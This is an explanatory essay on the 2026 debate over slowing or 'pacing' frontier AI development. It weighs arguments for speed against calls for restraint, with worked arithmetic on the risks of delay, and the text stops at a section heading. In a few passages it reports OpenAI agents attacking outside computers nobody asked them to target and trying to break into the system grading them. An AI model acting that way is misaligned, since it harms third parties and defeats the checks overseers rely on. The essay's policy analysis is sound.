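# From racing to pacing: how the speed of AI development became a matter of debate, and how to judge what caused it

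## What the pace of AI development means

The pace of AI development is the rate at which AI systems improve and spread. For years the companies that build the most capable systems competed to raise it, and most acted as if faster progress were better. In 2026 many people at these companies began to call for slower development. In July, 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower improvement across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day, as Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations recounts in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

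People on all sides of the debate use "the frontier" to mean the most capable AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. They agree much less on what it would mean for the frontier to move fast or slowly. "Pace" can refer to several different speeds, and "slowing down" to several different actions, some of which a company could take while its models improved faster than ever.

### From training to release

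A frontier model is a very large neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set these weights by training the network rather than by hand. Developers first gather and clean a huge number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, they run the network over this material for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does a little better. The result is a base model with broad knowledge that isn't specialised for any particular task.

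In post-training, developers first train the model on examples of the work they want. They then use reinforcement learning, letting the model attempt tasks, rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. The reward can come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code works. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification, then release it through a website, through paid access for other firms, or as an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. They can also deploy it only to their own staff, in which case the public's idea of the frontier is out of date.

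Until recently, most gains came from making pre-training bigger. Bengio and colleagues report that gains now increasingly come from post-training and from giving models more computing power to work through intermediate steps when they answer. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's published measure of pre-training strength barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though the later model was far more capable. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph of this measure is partly an artefact of measurement. Still, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering.

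An AI agent is a model that can take actions as well as answer questions. Developers surround the model with software, called scaffolding, that lets it make plans, pursue a goal and operate a computer. An agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, or hand part of the job to another agent. Agents matter to the pace of AI development because companies now use them for AI research.

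### Recursive self-improvement

*RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the idea that machines might speed up their own development to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark define full recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with complete autonomy. They wrote that this had not happened and was not inevitable.

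Most people now use the term more loosely, for AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building better ones. In that sense it is a matter of degree and has already begun. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic calculated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and had taken some part in more than 90%. People can cite the higher figure to argue that AI already builds AI, or the lower one to argue that humans are still in charge.

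The reason to expect acceleration is a loop: a better model speeds up research, which produces the next model sooner. How strong the loop is depends on the work that AI does not speed up. Favaro and Clark invoke Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI takes over tasks that used to fill a share *p* of the working time, and does them *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

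If *p* is 90% and *s* is ten, the team works about 5.3 times faster. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, the team would work only ten times faster, because people would still need as long as before for the remaining tenth. Anthropic has run into a version of this limit, because its staff could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. But the limit rises each time AI takes over more of the work that people still do. If people did none of it, Favaro and Clark expect that progress would depend on the supply of computing power and on how quickly AI systems found more efficient methods.

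### Four speeds

Growth in capability is how much the best models' abilities change over a given period. This is the speed that worries the signatories of the July statement. It brings both dangerous and useful abilities.

How often companies release models is different from how fast their models improve. A company can release more models by selling smaller, cheaper versions of existing ones, without advancing the frontier. It can also release nothing for months while its internal models improve.

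Spending on compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, is an input to AI development. By the time Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026, developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. A jump in spending may not bring an equal jump in capability, because the capability a dollar buys changes as methods improve and some of the money pays for serving existing users. A cut in spending may not affect capability straight away either, because data centres take years to plan and build.

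Pace can also refer to adoption, the rate at which people and firms take up the technology. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use the leading systems each week. In some countries over half the population uses AI, but the share is probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Adoption can keep rising without new models. Favaro and Clark expect that even if capability froze at its mid-2026 level, large changes would follow as firms reorganised around the models they already had.

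Anthropic's own record between October 2025 and October 2026 shows how much these speeds can differ. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated the test scores of Anthropic's models had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. The newest models in the analysis were available only inside the company, including three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue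 that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed.

So capability growth roughly doubled, the growth of training compute did not speed up, and releases showed only part of what was happening. If Anthropic had announced that autumn that it would release fewer models, the release count would have fallen while capability growth rose, and many people would have called it a slowdown.

The finding covers only one company, and outsiders cannot fully check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible readings.

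### Stopping, pausing, slowing and pacing

Stopping means ending an activity with no plan to resume it. For example, a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" systems, those too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A pause is a temporary halt to a defined activity, such as training models above a set size. A slowdown is any fall in speed, whether deliberate or caused by something like a chip shortage.

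Pacing is a deliberate slowdown in AI development so that safety work can keep up. Amodei wrote in September that it means companies take enough time to align their models (make them pursue what their developers and users intend) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. He wrote that it does not mean halting training or technical progress.

That leaves open what the paced speed should be slower than. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. Eth compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine onto a car that is already doing 65 miles an hour. On this reading, pacing need not slow AI development below its current speed. The wording of the July statement fits this reading, since its signatories say that no company or country can risk slowing the "acceleration" alone. Amodei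 went further and asked for companies to improve their models more slowly, though he warned that progress would still seem fast.

Suppose capability grew by 10 points on some scale last year and by 20 this year, and would grow by 40 next year if nobody held it back. A company that limits next year's growth to 25 has paced itself in Eth's sense, even though it will be moving faster than it did this year. Anyone who claims that a company has slowed down, or has failed to, needs to say whether the comparison is with the previous year or with what would otherwise have happened.

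A pause can also cover one activity or all of AI development. On 30 November Anthropic said that it had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) treated this as a pause, and it was one for that activity. In the essay that announced the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The two positions are compatible, because a company can pause one training run as a way of pacing everything else.

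Each of these acts also differs according to who takes part. A company can begin a unilateral pause at once, without anyone's agreement. Favaro and Clark think this would accomplish much less than a coordinated pause, because it would mainly change which company was ahead. A coordinated pause requires several well-funded developers, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and check that the others have stopped. This is hard because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, the hardware has many other uses, and a developer that cheats could take the lead.

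Much of what companies have offered is conditional. Favaro and Clark wrote that Anthropic would expect to slow or pause if a system for verification existed and if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Neither condition held when they wrote, so the pledge did not yet require Anthropic to change anything. Amodei's promise to stop if it ever seemed impossible to build AI safely is also conditional. It does not depend on what other developers do, but the company that would lose by stopping decides whether the condition is met. The six-week delay, by contrast, took effect immediately.

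Favaro and Clark also say that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides whether those conditions are met. Anthropic's delay meets that test in part. The trigger was Anthropic's decision to require better security and alignment than it then had. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that the delay will continue past January if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress, which means that Anthropic itself decides when the conditions are met.

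Amodei's case against a pause also depends partly on whether developers would pause alone or together. One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz objects, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that this seems to be about American companies pausing while China continues, and would like Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. The objection to this reason seems right. Amodei's other reasons, that AI brings great benefits and that people can build it safely, would also count against a universal pause, but the case against one would have to rest on them alone.

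### Who sets the pace

The model companies decide what to train and when to release it, and they want to earn revenue and lead the field. *Pacing the Frontier* says they face intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog essay that supports the statement, adds that the two companies behind the technology need to pay off debts and justify their valuations.

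Chip makers such as Nvidia sell more when their customers are racing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the September call. Cloud companies rent out the data centres where developers train and run many of the models, and need enough demand to earn back what the buildings cost. Some, including Google, also build frontier models. Investors fund all of this and want a return, which usually means growth.

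Unlike companies, governments can set rules for everyone at once, but they want AI's economic and military advantages as well as protection from its dangers. Donald Trump's administration has encouraged companies to police themselves on safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and Trump, like Huang, disagreed with the call to slow down.

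Given these interests, people were bound to explain in more than one way why those who had been competing on speed now asked for less of it. Amodei gave two reasons: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Others had been blunter when Anthropic talked in June about a pause. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* quotes David Sacks, a former Trump adviser, as saying that the company wanted the government to save people from Anthropic itself. It also reports the AI researcher Gary Marcus's view that the whole thing was rhetoric ahead of the share sale. These accounts do not exclude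 each other, because a sincere warning can also be profitable. They leave open how much of the change came from danger and how much from money, rivalry or politics.

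## Stating the old assumption: why faster was thought better

The faster-is-better assumption is the belief that faster growth in AI capability is, on balance, better than slower growth. Few people at the AI companies said this so bluntly. Some thought speed would save lives, while others thought only that going fast was better than their alternatives. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) admits that the company might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but had to prepare for the one it expected. A company with that view could still build as quickly as possible.

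People defended speed with five main arguments: that delay costs lives, that a rival will build advanced AI anyway, that a pause leads to a dangerous jump in capabilities later, that safety researchers need the best models, and that society learns by using AI in stages. These arguments don't all support the same kind of speed, and some are compatible with much slower development.

### Delay costs lives

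The investor Marc Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. In it, he argued that AI can save lives "if we let it", because medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together (quoted in Axios, *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, 2023). He concluded that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that preventing a life-saving AI from existing is a form of murder.

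Fortune (2023) replied that hardly anyone wanted to slow AI down in science and medicine, and asked about the lives that AI might end. The first reply is weaker now, because scientists also use the general models that people want to pace. The second matters more, because Andreessen counted the deaths that delay would cause but not any that it might prevent.

Both can go into one sum. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, which is 0.73%. Suppose, as generously to speed as possible, that advanced AI would end all death on the day it arrived. A year's delay would then cost 0.73% of the people alive. Suppose also that there is a probability *p* that its arrival kills everyone, and that a year of extra safety work would lower this probability by *d*. Delay saves more people than it costs if, approximately,

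*d* > 0.73% × (1 − *p*).

The last factor accounts for people who die during the delay but would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If the risk is 10%, a year's delay breaks even when it lowers the risk to about 9.3%. If the risk is 1%, the delay would have to remove almost three quarters of it. Below about 0.7%, no amount of safety progress could justify the delay by this calculation. If the catastrophe killed half of humanity rather than everyone, the required fall in risk would double.

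Andreessen was right that delay could do great harm, but that doesn't necessarily make it wrong. Someone who expects a year's work to remove a tenth of the risk should accept the delay if they put the risk at 10%, but not if they put it at 3%.

The break-even figure can fall if we count years of life instead of people, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old, whereas a catastrophe would also kill the young. If AI gave each person it saved ten more years, and the average person has 40 years left to lose, the figure would fall to about 0.18 percentage points. But if AI could stop ageing, an 80-year-old who lived to see it would gain as much as a child, and the figure would return to 0.73.

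The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes up this second possibility. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once then beats never launching if

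(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone. That holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and who will die without it.

The 97% figure is easy to misuse, because it compares launching now with never launching. The people who asked for pacing in 2026 wanted to launch later. For that choice Bostrom uses another model, in which safety work removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year. It follows from his formula that the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

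(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the rate afterwards and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. With his numbers the best delay is usually less than ten years, and often zero if the risk is low to begin with. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the work is soon done, and very slow progress favours one because waiting achieves little.

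The best length of delay depends heavily on *m*₀, the annual death rate. Bostrom sets it at 2.5%, because a constant rate that high gives an average of 40 more years of life. But only 0.73% of people die each year, since most deaths come late in life, and this lower number is the relevant one for a delay of a few years. If the starting risk is 20% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months at Bostrom's death rate, but roughly ten years at real death rates, allowing for the ageing of the people now alive. Using real death rates also lowers the starting risk below which it is best to launch immediately, from about 19% to about 6%.

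Bostrom tries a much lower death rate in a more elaborate version of the model, and the best pause gets only moderately longer. In that version, most of the safety gains come early in the pause, and he discounts future years of life at 3% a year. When he halves the discount rate, the best pauses get longer, especially where the risk starts high.

Counting future people changes the calculation far more than any of this. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that a delay in settling the universe would prevent an enormous number of future lives, but extinction would prevent all of them. By his estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, so a one-year delay would need to lower the risk by only a ten-millionth of a percentage point. He has not renounced this argument. In a discussion under the LessWrong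 version of his paper *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct stance.

Others think the newer paper does harm despite its caveats. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the accelerationism he finds in it, and in an essay by Amodei, abhorrent in present circumstances. Existing people's interests also differ. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so a policy that gives them extra weight would mean launching sooner. Binder's earlier model, in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), led to a related worry. A risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more. If such people decide, they will launch too early by everyone else's standards.

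Faster development was also thought better because its benefits would arrive sooner. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion from September 2026, includes the question of how much an eighteen-month pause would set back cancer cures. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so if the pause delayed a complete cure by the full eighteen months, about fifteen million more people would die. The toll can be large even if cures come slowly. If AI needs twenty years to conquer a disease, starting a year late means finishing a year late, with another year's worth of deaths. Delay does less harm only if something else is holding up the benefits. Bostrom himself notes that new treatments have to go through long clinical trials. If trials and hospitals were the bottleneck, and a year's delay in frontier AI therefore postponed new medicines by only three months, the toll would fall by three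 quarters.

| Assumptions about a year's delay | Fall in risk needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI would end all death at once; count people | 0.73 |
| AI would give each person it rescued ten more years; count years of life | 0.18 |
| AI would prevent half of all deaths; a year's delay holds up treatments by three months | 0.09 |
| Count everyone who might ever live | about 0.0000001 |

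These figures assume a small starting risk and would be somewhat lower for a large one. For every row except the last, people who know the field could reasonably disagree about whether a year of safety work would achieve that much.

### A rival will build it anyway

The argument from rivalry is that somebody else will soon build the same systems and it matters a great deal who builds them first, so anyone who stops alone gives up the lead without making the world safer. This argument works only if there are competitors who won't stop, whereas Andreessen's might persuade a company to hurry even if it had no competitors.

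Governments most often argue for faster AI development by saying that they must stay ahead of rival countries. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes Trump's version, "Whoever wins AI, wins", and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Amodei accepts part of this argument even in his call for pacing, because he worries about authoritarian states.

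*Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*, a December 2022 essay by AI Impacts founder Katja Grace, is the best-known reply. Grace noticed that people who feared AI might end the world had mostly dismissed slowing it as impossible. She pointed out that societies have held back valuable technologies before, such as human cloning and some kinds of genetic engineering, often without a world government to enforce it. She also doubted that AI development was a true arms race, in which each side is better off having the weapon than letting the other side have it. If the system would probably escape its makers' control and kill everyone, neither side gains by building it first. People may still race if they underestimate the danger, but then it would help to persuade them of it.

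It is hard to tell whether this applies to China. Hanania, in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, asks why a state so ready to suppress possible harms has not slowed its own AI research. One explanation is that its leaders don't believe in the danger. If so, an American slowdown alone would not make them stop. Alberto, who writes the Algorithmic Bridge newsletter, reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's development. But Amodei had combined his offer of coordination with tighter controls on selling chips to China, so we can infer little from the newspaper's hostility about how Beijing would respond to an offer without those controls.

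Even if all three premises are true, they leave more room to slow down than people often suppose. A developer that is six months ahead can use five of those months for safety work and still finish first. Bostrom calls this burning a lead, and finds it one of the more attractive kinds of pause because it needs no new regulator and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead. Competition with China is also a poor reason for one American company to race another, and Alberto thinks two American companies dominate the frontier.

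The dispute was still going in November 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supports a global pause, argued against pressing safety-minded companies to stop alone. According to Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander reasons that a global pause probably won't happen, and that without one, survival may depend on having careful people at the companies that carry on. Mowshowitz answers that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason not to quit. They differ mainly on how much good careful developers can do in a race, and Alexander's argument holds only if they can do quite a lot.

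### A pause stores up computing power

A hardware overhang is a stock of unused computing power that could make progress jump when a slowdown ends. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run triples each year. If developers stop training for two years while factories keep making chips, the first run after the pause could be nine times the size of the last one before it. Without the pause, developers would have scaled up in two threefold steps and could have studied the models from the first before taking the second.

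Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. He wrote that the safest course was for AGI (AI generally smarter than humans) to arrive soon and then improve slowly. If it arrived early, there would be "less of a compute overhang", so later systems would improve more gradually and people would have more time to solve safety problems by experiment. A forum post, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, states another premise the argument needs, that time during the final climb is worth more than time before it. Otherwise, the benefit of a longer preparation could outweigh that of a gentler climb. The post also gives a moratorium on large training runs as an example of how regulators could create an overhang.

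The premise about chips is the doubtful one. Factories make AI chips because AI companies buy them, and companies that couldn't use new chips would presumably order fewer. A pause that also covered chip purchases would leave fewer chips unused, and so would pacing, since developers who keep training use their hardware as it arrives. But Bostrom also lists an overhang of algorithms, which is harder to prevent because people can keep finding better methods without training a very large model. The algorithm overhang may now be the more serious problem, given METR's finding that Anthropic's speedup did not come from extra compute.

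OpenAI's conduct did not fit the argument that AGI should arrive while chips were scarce. In 2024, news outlets reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* pointed out the contradiction, and its author later added, in a note under the LessWrong copy, that OpenAI had secured computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025. OpenAI could correctly reply that chips in daily use are not an overhang, but Altman had claimed that there would be less hardware around when AGI came, and OpenAI was working to ensure that there would be more. The overhang therefore looks more like a slogan than a real reason for OpenAI's speed, though it remains a good reason to design a pause carefully.

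### Safety research needs the best models

Anthropic gave four reasons in March 2023 for doing safety research on frontier systems. The most serious problems might appear only in models near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from AI feedback based on written principles. Researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of the danger. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, repeated the argument to the US Senate.

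Anthropic acknowledged that research done for safety might speed up the spread of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. In his notes on Anthropic's statement, Matuschak found the statement unpersuasive because it ignored incentives. The company's founders, funders and employees would all gain from going faster, and Anthropic had not explained why they would resist that incentive, or how its actions would affect other companies.

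Anthropic's four reasons show that safety researchers need access to models close to the frontier, but not that anyone needs to push the frontier forward. Anthropic at first acted as if it saw this difference. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began releasing it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

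Amodei asks of any slowdown, "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks pausing AI made little sense in 2023, when an open letter proposed it. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were hardly capable of deception, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. In 2026 he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how AI goes right and wrong. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

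In terms of the break-even sum, Amodei is saying that *d*, the fall in risk from an extra year, was tiny in 2023 and is large now. Bostrom's model partly supports this. He expects safety research to be moderately productive before AGI-level systems exist, then to enjoy a "safety windfall" of very fast progress for some weeks or months once researchers can study such systems. He expects fairly fast progress for about another year, after which the easy discoveries run out. He therefore advises moving quickly towards AGI and pausing briefly before deploying it fully. He warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse a later one. But his model also counts slightly against Amodei, because the windfall begins only when AGI-level systems exist, and it is debatable whether the models of 2026 qualify.

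The comparison with bacteria overstates the case against slowing down in 2023. Anthropic's statement from that March describes work on Constitutional AI, on the internal mechanisms of models and on using models to test one another. Its researchers evidently had useful work to do with the systems of the time. Other useful work did not require powerful models. Amodei's plan calls for outside evaluators inside the companies, a legal way for competitors to coordinate, and a way to verify what other countries do. People could have started on all of this in 2023. Grace had already asked in her essay what could be done to slow AI besides a complete halt.

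Still, Amodei (2026) had written in January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, that much stronger action might become right, but that it would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than existed then. By September he believed that faster AI progress and the attacks by OpenAI's agents provided that evidence. Because he stated the condition before he said it was met, the condition is harder to dismiss as an excuse he made up afterwards for changing his mind. But he chose the condition and judged the evidence himself.

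### Society learns by using AI in stages

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* also argues for releasing AI step by step. If companies release gradually stronger systems, people and governments can see what each one does, adapt the economy and write rules while mistakes still do little harm. A company that builds in secret and then releases something far stronger gives society only one chance to respond correctly. Altman thought that developers, too, would learn more from releasing systems and quickly correcting them than from planning without real-world experience.

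This is a good argument for taking small steps, but not for taking them quickly. Legislators who need two years to understand and regulate a system gain little if three more appear in the meantime. Altman seems to have known this, because in the same post he said that OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous release if the harms began to outweigh the benefits. He also said that slowing down at critical moments would probably matter, and that the leading developers might at some point have to agree to limit the growth of computing power for new models. The argument also fails for models that a company keeps to itself, such as those that drove Anthropic's acceleration in 2026, because the public learns nothing from them.

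Altman's conditions drew suspicion from the start. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a 2023 Astral Codex Ten essay about the post, Alexander imagined an oil company that sees nothing wrong with its past drilling, has no plan to stop, and promises to do an amazing job on climate change at some indefinite later date. He worried that even an honest company might keep waiting for a final proof of danger that would never come.

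The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the speed of frontier AI development determines how fast society changes. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions are slow to reorganise. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. On this view, the speed of frontier development matters less than both its enthusiasts and its critics believe.

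Amodei agrees that AI is spreading slowly, but not with the conclusion. At the Dreamforce conference in September, he said that if AI development froze that day, people would be using perhaps 5–10% of the value available, according to TechRadar's *'We're going through a new industrial revolution'* (2026). If so, much of the near-term benefit of AI depends on hospitals, firms and schools learning to use what they already have, and slowing frontier development would do less harm than Andreessen feared. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, backed both independent evaluators and a faster spread of AI's benefits, The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports.

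Slow adoption is less reassuring about AI's dangers. AI companies adopt their own models almost immediately, so AI could speed up AI research even if the rest of the economy adopts it slowly. A swarm of agents that breaks into other people's computers can also harm people who aren't customers of AI companies.

### Jensen Huang's case for speed

Huang became the most prominent defender of speed after Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September 2026. Two days later, at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, he distinguished faults that engineers have seen from predictions that AI will destroy civilisation. He argued that the faults can be traced to causes and fixed, with isolated test environments and independent checks similar to financial audits. He saw no scientific basis for the predictions. Soha's *Jensen Huang bác bỏ thuyết tận thế*, a Vietnamese report of the event, adds that he cited earlier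 alarms that had not come true on time, including forecasts that AI would replace radiologists and quickly take over 90% of coding.

Huang also described recursive self-improvement as a combination of familiar methods, such as reinforcement learning and training on artificial data, and as no stranger than using new technology on any production line. He said that what a company does inside its laboratory is separate from what it releases, and that strict controls apply at release.

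The next day, at Dreamforce, Huang called speed versus safety "a false choice". He told companies to run as fast as they could, but to pause if they felt the company was out of control or the product would be unsafe. He thought new regulation unnecessary, according to the Guardian's report in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). On 18 September, he again urged the industry to move fast, as reported in CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed "as fast as we can"*. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports his caveat that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products.

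Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, argues that Huang's position hardened over several weeks, from conditional caution to the claim that there is no chance of AI ending the world by 2030. The timing looks wrong, because Dina places Huang's refusal to call AI fears a hoax weeks before the CBS interview, but Trump made the telephone call that prompted the refusal on 14 September, only four days before the interview. Huang also kept his proviso about safety throughout. His claim of zero probability was new, though, and Dina is right to object to it. A lack of scientific evidence for a disaster would justify saying that nobody knows the probability, not that it is zero.

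Huang's best point is that independent testing and better engineering can fix real faults without anyone having to agree on the odds of extinction. His coding example holds up less well now, at least at Anthropic, where staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The bigger weakness is that he relies on controls at release, which would come too late to stop what a model does before then. Companies now use their most capable models internally for months, and OpenAI's agents, in the middle of a task, attacked outside computers and tried to break into the system that was grading them.

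Huang and Amodei are closer on the principle than the headlines suggest. Both accept that a company should stop if it loses control, and both want some independent testing. Huang, who sells chips to all the competing companies, would leave the decision to stop to the company itself and treats incidents such as OpenAI's as faults to repair. Amodei, who also has a company to protect, sees OpenAI's incident as a warning about the whole industry and wants outside checks.

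### What companies acted on

An argument can sound sincere but have little effect on what a company does, so it is useful to check whether the company ever followed it against its own interests. The argument that delaying AI leads to preventable deaths does poorly on this test. It clearly moves some individuals, including Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But Andreessen opposed any deceleration and named no level of risk that would justify the deaths from delay, so a company could not use his version to decide when to slow down. His version has lasted well as a creed. His investment firm reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a 2023 discussion of it, on the first day of 2026.

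Anthropic followed its argument about safety research when it kept the first Claude from the public in 2022. It also generally declined to publish research that would make models more capable. The argument explains why the company wanted to be near the frontier, but not why it went on to lead. Amodei wrote in his second pacing essay that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes did, but says that at other times it did not. OpenAI's staged model releases fit Altman's argument, but they also suit a company that wants customers, so they are weak evidence either way.

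Rivalry accounts for more of what the companies did than the other four arguments. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read Amodei's January essay as a commitment to keep racing because others would go ahead regardless. Companies that reason this way may think going faster is worse and do it anyway. If they mean it when they call for everyone to slow down together, they would have wanted that all along, and only their estimate of whether the others might agree would have changed in September 2026.

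## Dating the change: from early dissent to the calls of 2026

Researchers objected to a race in AI long before any company had the money to run one, and the heads of several AI companies signed such objections while continuing to compete. By 2023 some of those leaders had said publicly that AI might cause human extinction. In July 2026 they or their senior staff said the industry needed a way to slow down in case it ever had to, but they did not say it should start holding back until September.

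### Dissent before 2023

In a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, Bostrom proposed that people should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them. He called this principle differential technological development and returned to it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It gives people a reason to argue about speed even if somebody will eventually invent everything. For example, if AI able to break into almost any computer would arrive in year 10, and good defences against it in year 13, the world would be exposed for three years. Delaying the attacking AI by two years, or bringing the defences forward by two, would cut the exposure to one year, though both technologies would still arrive.

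Bostrom addressed this advice to anyone who funds, regulates or does research. It had no signatories and no deadline. A company could follow half of it by hiring safety researchers while building more capable systems as fast as before. Amodei now uses "pacing" to mean the other half, which is slowing the development of those systems.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, brought AI researchers together at Asilomar in California. They agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. Under the principle on avoiding races, teams that develop AI should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards. The signatories included Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director. The principle had little effect on the speed of development,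 partly because it didn't mention speed. A company that thought its safety standards were high enough could sign and still go as fast as it liked, and nobody was responsible for checking.

OpenAI went further in its Charter of April 2018. It worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. The Charter suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Few early promises would have required a company to give up as much. But OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and it went on competing.

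### The open letters of 2023 and 2025

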